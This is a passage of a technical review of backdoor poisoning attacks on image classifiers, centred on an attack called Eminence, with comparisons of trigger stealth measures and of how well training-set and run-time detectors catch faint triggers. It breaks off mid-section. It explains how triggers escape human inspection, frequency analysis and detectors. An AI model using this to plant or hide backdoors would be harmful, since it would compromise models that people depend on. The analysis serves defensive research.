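Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, applied all four measures to CIFAR-10 images from ten attacks, including these:

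| Attack | Largest pixel change | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 0.811 | 25.8 | 0.956 | 0.004 |
| Blended (second picture mixed in) | 0.191 | 21.0 | 0.784 | 0.048 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 0.173 | 31.5 | 0.978 | 0.004 |
| Narcissus, training images | 0.063 | 24.2 | 0.818 | 0.055 |
| Narcissus, test images | 0.188 | 14.9 | 0.532 | 0.034 |

Which triggers count as faint depends on the measure. BadNets has by far the largest pixel change, because its patch replaces a few pixels almost completely. But it has a better PSNR than Blended or Narcissus because the rest of the picture stays the same. The LPIPS figures for Narcissus are odd, since its stronger test-time trigger scores better than the weaker one. On the other three datasets it scores worse, so one of these two figures may be a misprint.

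### What Eminence's blend weight means in decibels

Eminence blends its pattern φ into an image x with weight α, so each pixel value changes by α(φ − x). If the typical (root-mean-square) difference between pattern and picture is D, the mean squared error is (αD)² and

PSNR = −20 log₁₀(αD)

Feng and colleagues don't report D, so this example assumes a value of 0.3. The PSNR is about 36.5 dB at a weight of 0.05, 30.5 dB at 0.1 and 24.4 dB at 0.2. Lin and colleagues put most earlier invisible attacks between 26 and 34 dB. By that standard, the trigger would be fainter than usual at 0.05, typical at 0.1 and too strong at 0.2.

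These figures depend on the guess for D. Each would be 3.5 dB higher if D were 0.2, and 3.5 dB lower if D were 0.45. A D of 0.45 is quite possible, because Blended uses the same mixing formula and its measurements on CIFAR-10 fit a weight of about 0.2 and a D of about 0.45.

Eminence's attack worked least well at a weight of 0.05, the setting most likely to hide its trigger. Lin and colleagues also found that their attack worked less well when they made their triggers fainter. The weight used for Eminence's main results is unknown, so those results don't show that a trigger can be both reliable and hard to see.

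A PSNR within the usual range wouldn't show whether the trigger is well hidden either. Suppose α is 0.2 and the pattern's values vary by about 0.2 around the picture's average brightness. Where the pattern covers foliage that varies just as much, SSIM is about 0.95. Where it covers clear sky that varies by only 0.02, SSIM is about 0.49, and a person would probably see the pattern more easily there too. Yet PSNR is higher for the sky, at 27.9 dB, than for the foliage, at 24.9 dB.

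The same disagreement appears in real measurements. Lin and colleagues compared their triggers with the visible ones that Schneider and colleagues used to target every class. At their strongest setting, their triggers had a better PSNR than the visible ones (26.4 dB against 19.3 dB) but worse SSIM (0.69 against 0.82) and LPIPS (0.41 against 0.30). Their triggers did better on all three measures only at settings of 30 dB and above.

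### What people notice

Someone inspecting a training set usually has no original to compare with a suspicious image. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) use this point to defend a visible trigger in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*. Their attack, VSSC, uses a generative model to add an ordinary object to each picture, such as a harness on a dog. This changes many pixels substantially, but an inspector may see nothing wrong with a dog in a harness.

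A test with 40 people measured how well the trigger is hidden, following earlier studies of WaNet and BppAttack. The participants first learned how the attacks worked and what features to look for. For each attack, they then sorted 20 images, ten of them poisoned, for a total of 800 answers.

The average error rate was 1.1% for SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern, and 1.9% for Blended. It was 21.4% for BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour shades, and 35.4% for WaNet. The rate was 51.3% for VSSC, about the same as guessing.

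VSSC's result is not directly comparable with the others because its participants had to tell dogs with an artificial harness from dogs with a real one, whereas participants for the other attacks had to tell triggered images from ordinary ones. VSSC's 51.3% error rate shows that the generated harnesses looked real, not that people failed to see them. Each error rate also comes from only 20 pictures, so a different selection could change it noticeably.

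The result for Blended is the most relevant to Eminence, because both attacks use the same formula to mix in a fixed pattern. The comparison is imperfect, since Blended's pattern was a recognisable picture, Eminence's starts as random noise, and the weights may differ. Still, the result shows that people who know what to look for can easily spot a faint mixed-in pattern. Feng and colleagues classify Blended's trigger as invisible in their summary table, which suggests that they use the word loosely.

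People who label or check images professionally would probably miss more triggered images than these participants did. They would not have been told, as the participants were, that half the images were poisoned, and they might see thousands of ordinary images before a triggered one. A study of Eminence would therefore be more realistic if it hid a few triggered images in a large set and gave people some other reason to look through it.

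### How a wrong label can reveal a poisoned image

Even a perfectly hidden trigger would not conceal a dirty-label attack, because anyone who inspects a poisoned image can still see that its label is wrong, even at a PSNR of 40 dB. None of the four measures can detect the wrong label, because they only compare images.

The mistakes are easiest to see when an inspector looks at one class at a time. In CIFAR-100, all five of Eminence's poisoned images would appear among about 500 genuine pictures of the target class, which a person could look through in a few minutes.

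A wrong label doesn't prove that someone attacked the dataset, since annotators make mistakes too. If they mislabelled one image in a thousand, CIFAR-10 would contain 50 accidental wrong labels as well as the attacker's five. But the inspector wouldn't need to tell them apart, because deleting every mislabelled image would remove the poison.

The clean-label version of Eminence avoids this risk. Feng and colleagues report nearly the same success rates for both versions, so if those results hold up, an attacker has little reason to change labels. How faint the trigger is then matters more, because the trigger is the only thing a person could notice.

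### Traces in the frequencies

Software can find regular patterns that people overlook, for example by splitting an image into slow and fast waves, as the low-frequency attacks do. A small change to every pixel can then appear as a large change in the strength of a single wave.

The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, turns the 1,024 pixel values of a 32 by 32 block into the strengths of 1,024 waves. With the usual scaling, adding 64 to one strength changes the pixels by only about 2 brightness levels out of 255, because the change spreads over the whole block. A person would probably see no difference, but a program that examines the wave strengths would find the full change of 64 in one of them.

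In *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (not the team that developed VSSC) use this effect to hide a trigger. Their attack, FTrojan, separates the picture's brightness from its colour, since people are less sensitive to small changes in colour. It then slightly strengthens one medium-frequency and one high-frequency wave in the colour channels and converts the result back into an ordinary image.

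FTrojan's images had a PSNR of 40.9 dB and an SSIM of 0.995 on both CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. The four earlier attacks in the same comparison had a PSNR of at most 25.3 dB. With 5% of the training images poisoned, FTrojan succeeded more than 99% of the time on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was still high with 0.1% poisoned, or 50 images. A very faint trigger can therefore work with fairly few poisoned images, although 50 is still ten times as many as Eminence uses.

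Wang and colleagues also report that existing anomaly-detection methods failed to find FTrojan's changes to the frequencies. A detector designed to look for regularities might do better, because the trigger adds the same amount to the same frequencies every time.

FTrojan uses waves of two frequencies as a compromise, because high frequencies are easily lost and large changes to low frequencies are easier to see. In the VSSC experiments, Wang and colleagues found that noise and compression could make almost all the invisible triggers they tested ineffective. Printing the images and photographing them again also made the triggers much less effective. On pictures of dogs, Blended's success rate fell from 97.3% to 26.2%, and the rate for SSBA, another attack with an invisible trigger, fell from 99.4% to zero. VSSC's rate stayed above 95%.

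Eminence's trigger probably leaves a trace in the image's frequencies too. The trigger starts as random noise, which is roughly equally strong at low and high frequencies, whereas most of the variation in a photograph is at low frequencies. Even a faint trigger could therefore stand out at high frequencies, unless the optimisation smooths it. Feng and colleagues don't analyse the trigger's frequencies, although anyone with the finished trigger could do so in seconds.

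### Footprints inside the model

A trigger that is hard to see in an image can still have obvious effects inside the network. Tajalli and colleagues argue that nobody can measure stealthiness itself, because no set of tests covers every possible way to find a backdoor. They instead measure footprints, the differences between clean and backdoored behaviour, in images, features and weights.

Their study, published in October 2026, covers ten attacks, three architectures and four datasets. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. The main comparison uses 76 backdoored ResNet-18 models. The study does not test Eminence, and the lowest poison rate tested, 0.3%, is 30 times Eminence's.

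One of the measures for features is the silhouette score, which shows whether poisoned and clean images form separate clusters. For each image, let a be the average distance to other images in its own group and b the average distance to the other group. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 1 and b is 4, the score is 0.75, so the groups are clearly separate. A score near zero means they overlap.

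This score can be misleading if the poisoned images form several clumps, one for each original class. The distances between clumps make the value of *a* large, even if every clump lies close to the clean images of the target class. Tajalli and colleagues added CDBI, which compares each clump with the target class separately. It divides the sum of the two groups' spreads by the distance between their centres. A higher score means that the poisoned images are better hidden. For example, two groups with a spread of 1 each score 0.5 if their centres are 4 apart and 2 if they are 1 apart. Both measures use a two-dimensional map of the features. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, CDBI's ranking of the attacks from this map agreed only moderately with its ranking from the raw features.

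For the weights, the study estimates how strongly a channel, one of the network's internal filters, can amplify its input, and measures how much the channel's output changes when the trigger appears. A defender could calculate the amplification from the weights alone. The other measures of features and weights all require the trigger or the poisoned images, so a large footprint doesn't mean that a defender would find the backdoor.

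The following selection shows the average size of each attack's footprints, as a rank from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest) among the models trained on the same dataset:

| Attack | Method | Images | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | Fewer colour shades | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| BadNets | Small patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended | Second picture mixed in | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
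| Adap-Patch | Patches, designed to keep features mixed | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | Optimised pattern, clean labels | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Optimised pattern, controlled training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFBA | Small patch, edited weights | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

No family of attacks left small traces in images, features and weights alike. BppAttack left the smallest traces in images, Adap-Patch in features and Grond in weights. Grond was the most balanced across the three, but it requires control of the training, so an attacker who can only supply data could not use it.

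These ranks show only how the attacks compare with one another. An attack with a rank of 0.42 could be easy to find, or the whole group could be hard to find. The paper also describes a trade-off in which a fainter trigger tends to leave larger traces in the weights. The evidence for this is weaker, because the correlation is only −0.24 and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.41 to 0.07. The study does establish that a small footprint in one place is a poor guide to the footprint in others. The average correlation was 0.50 higher between measures of the same place than between measures of different places (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.62).

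A faint trigger is not evidence that Eminence leaves few traces in the model. There is some reason to expect large traces in the features, because the attacker optimises the trigger to gather images of every class into one tight cluster. If the victim's network kept that cluster separate from genuine images of the target class, triggered images would have a high silhouette score. Training could instead merge the two groups, and only measuring poisoned models would show which happens.

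A low poison rate doesn't guarantee that a backdoor is well hidden in the model either. On CIFAR-10, cutting BadNets' poison rate from 5% to 0.3% lowered its silhouette score from 0.51 to 0.36 but roughly doubled the trigger's effect on the most responsive channel. The attack succeeded 100% of the time at both rates.

### Faint in training, stronger in use

Narcissus strengthens its trigger at test time, which lowered the PSNR from 24.2 to 14.9 dB in the CIFAR-10 tests. Adap-Patch also has two versions of its trigger, with a PSNR of 28.7 dB in training and 18.2 dB in use.

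The person who checks the training data sees the faint version of the trigger, while whoever monitors the images that reach the deployed model sees the strong one. Tajalli and colleagues recommend that researchers state which version they measured. Feng and colleagues describe a single blending formula for training and deployment, so Eminence's trigger is presumably equally visible in both.

### Why a failed backdoor can look well hidden

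Tajalli and colleagues also ran Narcissus at a poison rate of 0.3% on every dataset. It succeeded 98.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.0% on TinyImageNet, but only 33.1% on CIFAR-100 and 13.6% on Imagenette. Having too few poisoned images may explain the result on Imagenette, which is so small that 0.3% is only a few dozen images, but it can't explain the result on CIFAR-100, where the attacker altered 150 images, or 30% of the target class. An attack that needs very little poison on one dataset may therefore need much more on another, even one with similar photographs.

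An attack can appear well hidden because the model never learned the backdoor. The failed attack on Imagenette, for example, had a silhouette score of about zero, which would usually suggest excellent concealment. A model that hasn't learned the backdoor treats a dog image containing the trigger like any other dog image. Its features stay close to those of other dog images, and no channel needs to respond strongly to the trigger.

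On Imagenette, BppAttack succeeded 73.6% of the time at a poison rate of 5%, and its trigger changed the most responsive channel by 59.2. At a poison rate of 0.3%, it succeeded only 1.0% of the time, and the change was 0.4. A reader who saw only the change of 0.4 would wrongly conclude that using less poison had hidden the backdoor almost perfectly.

Tajalli and colleagues repeated their rankings without models whose success rate was below 60%, and then without those below 80%. The same three attacks still had the smallest footprints in images, features and weights. Adap-Patch and Grond had only one model left each at the stricter limit, so the researchers retrained both attacks 14 more times. In every run, each attack had a smaller footprint than all 28 comparison models on two of the measures for its own area.

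Any test of how well Eminence is hidden at its usual poison rate would face the same difficulty. Most competing attacks barely work when only 0.01% of the images are poisoned, so they would leave small traces in the model simply because they had failed. A fair test would give each attack enough poisoned images to succeed about equally often, then compare the traces.

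## Detection trials on training data and incoming images

Most measurements of the traces a backdoor leaves require the trigger or a list of the poisoned images. A defender has neither, so practical detectors must work without them. Some screen the training set before the trainer builds the final model, and others check each image the deployed model receives. Feng and colleagues expect victims to filter suspicious data during collection, but every detector they tested against Eminence checks incoming images.

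A detector's recall is the share of poisoned or triggered images it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags. Recall means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flagged every image would have perfect recall.

### Four ways to screen a training set

Tran, Li and Madry proposed spectral signatures in 2018. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, then takes one class at a time and collects the features of every image with that label. Subtracting the class average leaves each image's deviation from it. The defender finds the single direction in which these deviations vary most and scores each image by the square of its deviation in that direction. The images with the highest scores are the suspects. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, describe the usual rule as removing 1.5 times as many images as the defender expects to be poisoned.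 (They are not the team that developed IU.)

The method depends on the poisoned images shifting the features in a common direction, by enough to outweigh the natural variation within the class. A few images can't easily do that. If a share p of the class lies a distance d from the rest, the variance in that direction rises by p(1 − p)d². Suppose the clean images have a standard deviation of s in their most variable direction. With 500 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, the shift outweighs the natural variation once d exceeds about 3.5s. With only five poisoned images, d must exceed about 32s.

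Activation clustering, from the same year, also compares the features of images that share a label. It splits them into two groups with k-means, which makes each group as compact as possible. The defender then looks for signs that one group is poisoned, such as being much smaller than the other.

This assumes that the poisoned images form their own group, and five images would again have to be very far from the rest. If the clean features form a bell-shaped cloud, splitting 5,000 of them in half reduces the spread more than separating five poisoned images does, unless those five are at least 25 standard deviations away. The algorithm would therefore usually split the clean class in two. Abbasi and colleagues consider spectral and activation filters effective against many dirty-label and patch-style poisons, which attackers typically use in larger numbers.

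Confusion training, which Qi, Xie and colleagues published in 2023, requires a small set of images that the defender knows to be clean. The defender gives these images random labels, most of them wrong, and trains a model on them together with the suspect data. The wrong labels make the model stop associating ordinary features, such as whiskers, with labels such as "cat". The model still associates the trigger with the attacker's label, because none of the clean images contains the trigger. If the model still predicts a suspect image's given label, the image probably contains a trigger. The full method repeats this in several rounds, concentrating on the images that the model still fits best.

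The method assumes that a model can learn the trigger separately from ordinary content. That is reasonable for a black square in a corner, but less so for a Narcissus trigger, which exaggerates features that models already associate with the target class. The wrong labels may therefore weaken the trigger's effect too.

ASSET (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) also needs a small clean set. The defender trains a model on the clean and suspect images with opposite goals, raising its error on one set and lowering it on the other. Most suspect images resemble the clean ones, so the two effects largely cancel out for them. Poisoned images have no counterpart in the clean set, so nothing offsets the effect on them and their errors become unusual. An inner step picks out the most suspicious images in each batch, which makes the separation clearer. ASSET therefore relies on the clean set being representative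 and on the batches containing some poison.

### Results on Blended and Narcissus

Lin, Yu and colleagues compared RPP, their own detector, with 12 others on CIFAR-10. These are some of the results for two attacks whose triggers cover the whole image:

| Method | Blended: recall | Blended: false alarms | Narcissus: recall | Narcissus: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 91.8% | 4.9% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
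| Activation clustering | 96.4% | 5.7% | 9.3% | 26.7% |
| Confusion training | 95.2% | 6.3% | 22.1% | 17.5% |
| ASSET | 83.1% | 16.0% | 92.1% | 4.3% |
| RPP | 98.8% | 6.1% | 96.1% | 19.6% |

Lin, Yu and colleagues report that every attack in this comparison succeeded more than 90% of the time, but they don't state the poison rate. Several of their other experiments use 0.3%, far above Eminence's rate.

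A good result on Blended did not predict a good result on Narcissus. Activation clustering did worse than chance on Narcissus, flagging clean images almost three times as often as poisoned ones. This would happen if it had split clean classes in two, which the calculation above suggests it should do when poisoned images are rare or close to the clean ones.

ASSET detected Narcissus better than it detected Blended. Four of Narcissus's designers (Zeng, Pan, Lyu and Jia) also worked on ASSET, so they had this kind of attack in mind. The test by Lin, Yu and colleagues is a useful outside check.

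ASSET's recall on Narcissus fell to 51.7% when one class was ten times as large as each of the others, and to 2.0% when it was 200 times as large. Lin, Yu and colleagues think this is partly because many batches then contain little or no poison, which makes it hard to decide how many images in a batch to treat as suspicious. The same difficulty should arise with Eminence even when the classes are equal in size. With five poisoned images in 50,000 and batches of 128, at least 386 of the 391 batches would contain no poison. The imbalance tests also changed the size of the training set and the model's bias towards the largest class, so they don't show how much of the fall came from batches with little or no poison.

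### RPP and its guarantees

RPP flags images whose predictions barely change when the defender adds random noise. The reasoning is that a working trigger keeps sending an image to the target class, while noise can easily change the prediction for an ordinary picture. The defender first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data. The next step is to add noise to each image three times and calculate

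score = average over the noisy copies of max |p(x) − p(x + noise)|

where p is the model's list of class probabilities and the maximum is the largest change for any class. If the largest changes in the three copies are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, the score is 0.02. An ordinary image might have changes of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, for a score of 0.5.

The defender sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest score among 100 images known to be clean. Any suspect image that scores at or below the threshold counts as poisoned. If other clean images score like these 100, about 6% of them will be flagged too, and the paper gives 6% as an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

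The false-alarm rate in the Narcissus test was 19.6%. One possible reason is that the preliminary model had trained on the inspected images but not on the 100 reference images. Networks tend to be more confident about images they have trained on, so the inspected images could have scored lower. When Lin, Yu and colleagues drew both sets of images from a single reserved pool in a separate check, the false-alarm rate stayed within the limit. But the difference in training can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have raised the rate in the BadNets test, where the rate was 5.9%.

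The proof doesn't fully support the second guarantee, that RPP will detect any trigger above a certain size. It shows that noise must change the target-class probability by at least a certain amount, and that this minimum is larger for small triggers. A very small trigger therefore can't score below the threshold, so RPP will miss it. A larger trigger may score below the threshold, but the proof doesn't ensure that it will.

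Lin, Yu and colleagues argue that very small triggers pose little threat because they rarely work at low poison rates. They tested nine attacks with small triggers on handwritten digits, poisoning 0.3% of the images, and the attacks succeeded 14% to 36% of the time. Their argument may not apply to Eminence, which supposedly combines a faint trigger with a still lower poison rate.

RPP's measured results are better than its proofs. On balanced CIFAR-10, its recall was between 89.0% and 98.8% for all ten attacks compared, with false-alarm rates between 3.2% and 19.6%. Training the preliminary model and checking all 50,000 images would take only about 23 minutes on one Nvidia A100, a processor common in data centres. RPP requires the preliminary model to have learned the backdoor, which is likely if the attack works at all.

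### Five poisoned images among 50,000

Even a good detector produces a list that consists almost entirely of clean images when the poison is this rare. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate at every poison rate, which is generous given how the methods above depend on numbers. On CIFAR-10 it would flag:

| Poison rate | Poisoned images | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Poisoned share of the list |
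|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 2,250 | 2,375 | 49% |
| 0.05% | 25 | 22 or 23 | about 2,500 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 4 or 5 | about 2,500 | 0.2% |

About half of the flagged images are poisoned at the 5% poisoning rate common in tests of older attacks, compared with about one in 550 at Eminence's rate. If the detector catches or misses each of the five poisoned images independently, it has a 59% chance of flagging them all.

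At their rates in the Narcissus test, ASSET would flag about 2,150 images and RPP about 9,800. For half of the flagged images to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one clean image in 11,000. No detector in the comparison came close to that rate without missing all or nearly all of the poisoned images.

A newer detector, SCR, has lower false-alarm rates, averaging below 2% on each of the three datasets, and it caught at least 98% of the poisoned images in every setting tested. Against Adap-Blend, a version of Blended designed to keep the features of poisoned and clean images mixed, SCR flagged 0.30% of the clean images, while a competing method, AGPD, flagged 33.43%. On CIFAR-10, SCR's rate would mean 150 false alarms, few enough for one person to check quickly.

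SCR first identifies suspicious classes, then removes images only from those. It flagged no classes in the three unpoisoned datasets, so it removed no images. This approach avoids discarding data from unattacked classes, but it can remove poisoned images only if the first step flags the attacked class. Five poisoned images in a class of 5,000 would provide much less evidence of an attack than several hundred would.

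### What to do with the flagged images

The simplest response is to delete every image on the list. This removes 2,500 images, or 5% of CIFAR-10's training set, which may not matter much. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) gives some support for this, though in models that learn from pictures paired with captions. Removing the most suspicious 10% of a poisoned collection of about three million pairs barely changed accuracy on clean images.

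False alarms could do more harm in a smaller or less repetitive dataset. The harm also depends on which images the detector flags. If all 2,500 false alarms came from one CIFAR-10 class, that class would lose half its images. The detector may also be more likely to flag unusual but genuine pictures, such as a cat photographed from above, and a model trained without them would be worse at recognising them.

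Deleting poisoned images can help even if some remain. In Hayase and Oh's experiment, a single designed image had little effect, while ten worked most of the time. If Eminence behaves similarly, removing four of its five images would nearly defeat it, but Feng and colleagues report no results for fewer than five.

A person could also check the listed images, which would take about three and a half hours for 2,500 images at five seconds each. That should be enough to find mislabelled poison, but in a clean-label attack the reviewer would have to see the trigger. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) suggests that this can be impossible. In its study, 20 people who had been told what triggers typically look like tried to pick the poisoned image from groups of five, and they did no better than guessing. However, people in an earlier study found Blended's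 trigger easily, and nobody knows where Eminence's trigger would fall between the two.

Software might do better than a person here, because Eminence adds the same pattern to every poisoned image. A defender could filter out the smooth parts of each flagged image and compare the fine detail that remains. Unrelated photographs should have little fine detail in common unless both contain the trigger. A list of 2,500 images contains about 3.1 million pairs, which a computer can compare quickly. This would work only if the trigger has enough fine detail to stand out, and near-duplicate photographs would also match. The comparison would not work against an attack that makes a separate trigger for each image.

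Records of who supplied the images could also narrow the list. Suppose someone uploaded exactly five images and the detector flagged all of them. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of this happening to an innocent contributor is about 3 in 10 million, assuming the alarms are independent. Even among 10,000 such contributors, it would be unlikely to happen to anyone. The check would be much weaker if the attacker had used several accounts.

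Keeping only the images that two detectors both flag would also shorten the list. If their errors were independent, two detectors with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would both flag about 125 clean images and four of the five poisoned ones. The errors probably overlap, though, because both detectors are likely to flag the same strange-looking images.

Finally, the trainer can keep the flagged images but trust them less. The paper on picture-caption models suggests combining detection with a training method that treats the safe and risky parts of the data differently. For a classifier, the trainer could use the flagged images without their labels. A clean image flagged by mistake would then lose only its label, so the trainer could accept a longer list of flagged images.

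### How run-time detectors work

Run-time detectors check images as they reach the trained model. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a last line of defence for users without access to the model's training data or weights. The defender usually changes the image or the model slightly and checks whether the output changes suspiciously.

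STRIP lays a series of clean pictures over the incoming image and records the model's class probabilities for each mixture. Mixing a frog with a truck, a ship and a horse should produce varied and uncertain answers. If the frog picture contains a trigger, the model should keep answering with the target class. STRIP measures the uncertainty by the entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the classes. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an entropy of about 1.5, while 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.08. A low average entropy across the mixtures suggests a trigger.

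STRIP works only if the trigger survives the mixing. A patch usually does because it is strong and local, but a faint pattern spread over the whole image may not, since mixing two pictures equally halves the pattern's strength. Eminence's success rate falls sharply when its trigger is weaker, so STRIP might well miss it. Feng and colleagues did not test STRIP.

SCALE-UP brightens an image by multiplying every pixel value by two, three and so on, capping each value at maximum brightness. A pixel value of 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.9, and then stays at 1. The score is the fraction of brightened copies that the model classifies the same way as the original, so four out of five gives 0.8. An ordinary picture gradually washes out and its classification tends to change, while a triggered image should stay in the target class. Unlike STRIP's mixing, the multiplication makes a faint pattern stronger,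 at least until the pixels reach full brightness.

At each layer of the network, Beatrix measures which channels respond together by multiplying their outputs position by position and summing the products. The table of these sums for every pair of channels is called a Gram matrix. Beatrix also uses higher powers of the outputs, which can bring out differences that the plain sums miss. It then compares the results with the normal range for clean images of the predicted class. If a trigger makes the model classify a frog as a cat, the image should produce channel combinations that are unusual for cats. Liu, Li and colleagues point out that Beatrix needs access to the model's internals and some clean images.

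IBD-PSC changes the model instead of the image. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. The defender makes a few copies of the model with larger scaling values in several of these layers, then averages the copies' confidence in the original model's answer. Confidences of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99 would be suspicious, because for a clean image they might fall to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2.

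Liu, Li and colleagues built a detector called TeCo that needs only the model's final answers, not its probabilities or any clean images. It applies 15 kinds of damage to the image, such as blur, noise and compression, at five levels of severity, and records the level at which the answer first changes. In their experiments, a backdoored model's predictions were about equally robust to all 15 kinds on clean images but unevenly robust on triggered ones. TeCo therefore calculates the standard deviation of the recorded levels, and a high value suggests a trigger. For example, if the answer changes at levels 3, 4, 3 and 4 for four kinds of damage, the standard deviation is 0.5. If it changes at levels 1 and 2 for two kinds and never changes for the other two, which are recorded as 6, the standard deviation is about 2.3.

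TeCo may need as many as 75 extra predictions per image, causing the kind of delay that Abbasi and colleagues list as a drawback of run-time detection. The attacks in TeCo's tests poisoned 10% of the training set.

### Results for run-time detectors on faint triggers

Lin, Yu and colleagues included several run-time detectors in their comparison, though they used them to screen training images. Their results for the same two attacks were:

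| Method | Blended: recall | Blended: false alarms | Narcissus: recall | Narcissus: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 84.4% | 15.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| SCALE-UP | 77.1% | 20.1% | 67.3% | 19.5% |
| IBD-PSC | 97.9% | 5.1% | 93.1% | 24.7% |
| BBCaL | 96.8% | 12.4% | 86.6% | 9.4% |
| TED | 94.3% | 6.4% | 91.7% | 10.5% |

BBCaL and TED both date from 2024. BBCaL tests how the model's behaviour changes under random disturbances. TED checks whether an image's representation changes through the network's layers in the same way as those of other images of its predicted class.

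STRIP missed every Narcissus image, which fits the idea that mixing images destroys a faint pattern. The other four detectors caught most of them, so some detectors can find a faint trigger that covers the whole picture. False alarms are the larger problem. IBD-PSC's false-alarm rate rose from 5.1% on Blended to 24.7% on Narcissus, and even the best of the four flagged almost one clean image in ten.

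At run time, a Narcissus attacker would use a stronger version of the trigger than the one in the training images. Detectors that check for stable predictions might catch this stronger version more easily, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the detectors would perform after deployment.

### Eminence against Beatrix, IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP

Feng and colleagues report that Beatrix and IBD-PSC typically detected less than 10% of the images carrying Eminence's trigger. Flagging one image in ten at random would detect about as many. SCALE-UP had clearly higher recall.

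Beatrix's failure is a little surprising, because one might expect a tight cluster of triggered images to have unusual channel combinations. Its low recall is some evidence that training merges the triggered images with the target class instead. Alternatively, the threshold may have been too strict to flag more than a few images.

The result for IBD-PSC contrasts with its 93.1% recall on Narcissus. The design of Eminence may explain the difference. If triggered images end up close to a decision boundary, the target class leads only slightly, and changes to the model could easily change the prediction. A detector that looks for stable confidence would then treat these images as clean. But SCALE-UP also relies on stable predictions and did better, which counts against this explanation. Measuring the model's confidence on triggered images would help test it.

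Feng and colleagues report accuracy, precision, recall and F1, but their discussion doesn't give the false-alarm rates or the share of test images that carried the trigger, which a defender would want to know. Precision is the share of flagged images that are triggered, and F1 combines precision with recall. Both depend heavily on the mix of images. A detector with 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has a precision of 86% and an F1 of 0.71 if half the images are triggered, but a precision of 0.6% and an F1 of 0.01 if one image in 1,000 is triggered.

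### SCALE-UP and the poison rate

Feng and colleagues attribute SCALE-UP's better result largely to the detector's "aggressive design and assumptions" and write that its power drops in realistic settings with much lower poison rates.

The argument about poison rates is weak. SCALE-UP tests one incoming image at a time and doesn't use the training set. Once the model is trained, SCALE-UP's recall depends on how the model responds to a triggered image, regardless of how many poisoned images were used to plant the backdoor. Eminence's standard rate also amounts to only five images in CIFAR-10, so a tenth of it would be half an image.

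The poison rate could still matter indirectly, since a model that saw less poison might respond less strongly to the trigger. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) offers a little evidence on this from a different kind of model, one that answers questions about pictures. It tests a detector for triggers that draw the model's attention abnormally. The detector still had 97% recall when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data. At 0.1% the backdoor didn't work, so there was nothing to detect. This suggests that a backdoor can remain detectable for as long as it works, though the experiment covered only three attacks, none of which worked at a poison rate near Eminence's.

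Feng and colleagues' argument would be stronger if they meant the share of triggered images among those the deployed model receives. That share is probably tiny, and it determines what fraction of alarms are false. If a service received 100,000 images a day and ten carried a trigger, SCALE-UP, at its rates on Narcissus, would catch about seven of the ten and raise about 19,500 false alarms. The criticism that SCALE-UP is too aggressive then seems fair, but it would apply equally if the attack had poisoned 5% of the training set.

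Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. At a company door with 1,000 entries a day, a 20% false-alarm rate would stop 200 people. The company might accept this, at least at a sensitive entrance, if those people only had to show a badge. The same rate would be unacceptable for an automatic system that has to act on every image immediately, such as one that reads road signs.

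A run-time detector can also be useful with moderate recall, because the attacker has to get past it each time. With 67% recall, a single attempt has about a one-in-three chance of going unnoticed. If the outcomes are independent, three attempts all go unnoticed less than 4% of the time. The outcomes may not be independent, because Eminence uses the same pattern every time, and a detector that misses it on one photograph of a person's face may well miss it on the next.

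## Detection and repair trials on the trained model

A defender can also examine the trained model itself. This avoids having to find five poisoned images among 50,000, and the defender can do it before the model receives any triggered images. Someone who downloads a finished model may have no other option except a run-time detector. If the model looks suspicious, the defender can discard it or try to repair it.

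Feng and colleagues tested three repair methods against Eminence but did not test any detector that examines the whole model, so the evidence on detection comes from other attacks.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Trigger inversion looks for a backdoor by searching for a small change that sends many images to one class. The first method of this kind was Neural Cleanse, published in 2019. It needs the model's weights and some clean images. For each class t, it searches for a pattern p and a mask m that alter every image x in the same way:

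x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. The search minimises

(average error on the altered images, with t as the right answer) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

The first part favours changes that send images to class t, the second favours small masks, and λ sets the balance between them. Getting an ordinary model to classify a truck as a cat should require changing much of the picture, but a small patch may be enough if the model has a backdoor that leads to "cat".

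Neural Cleanse repeats the search for every class and looks for one whose mask is unusually small. These mask sizes are invented to illustrate the calculation:

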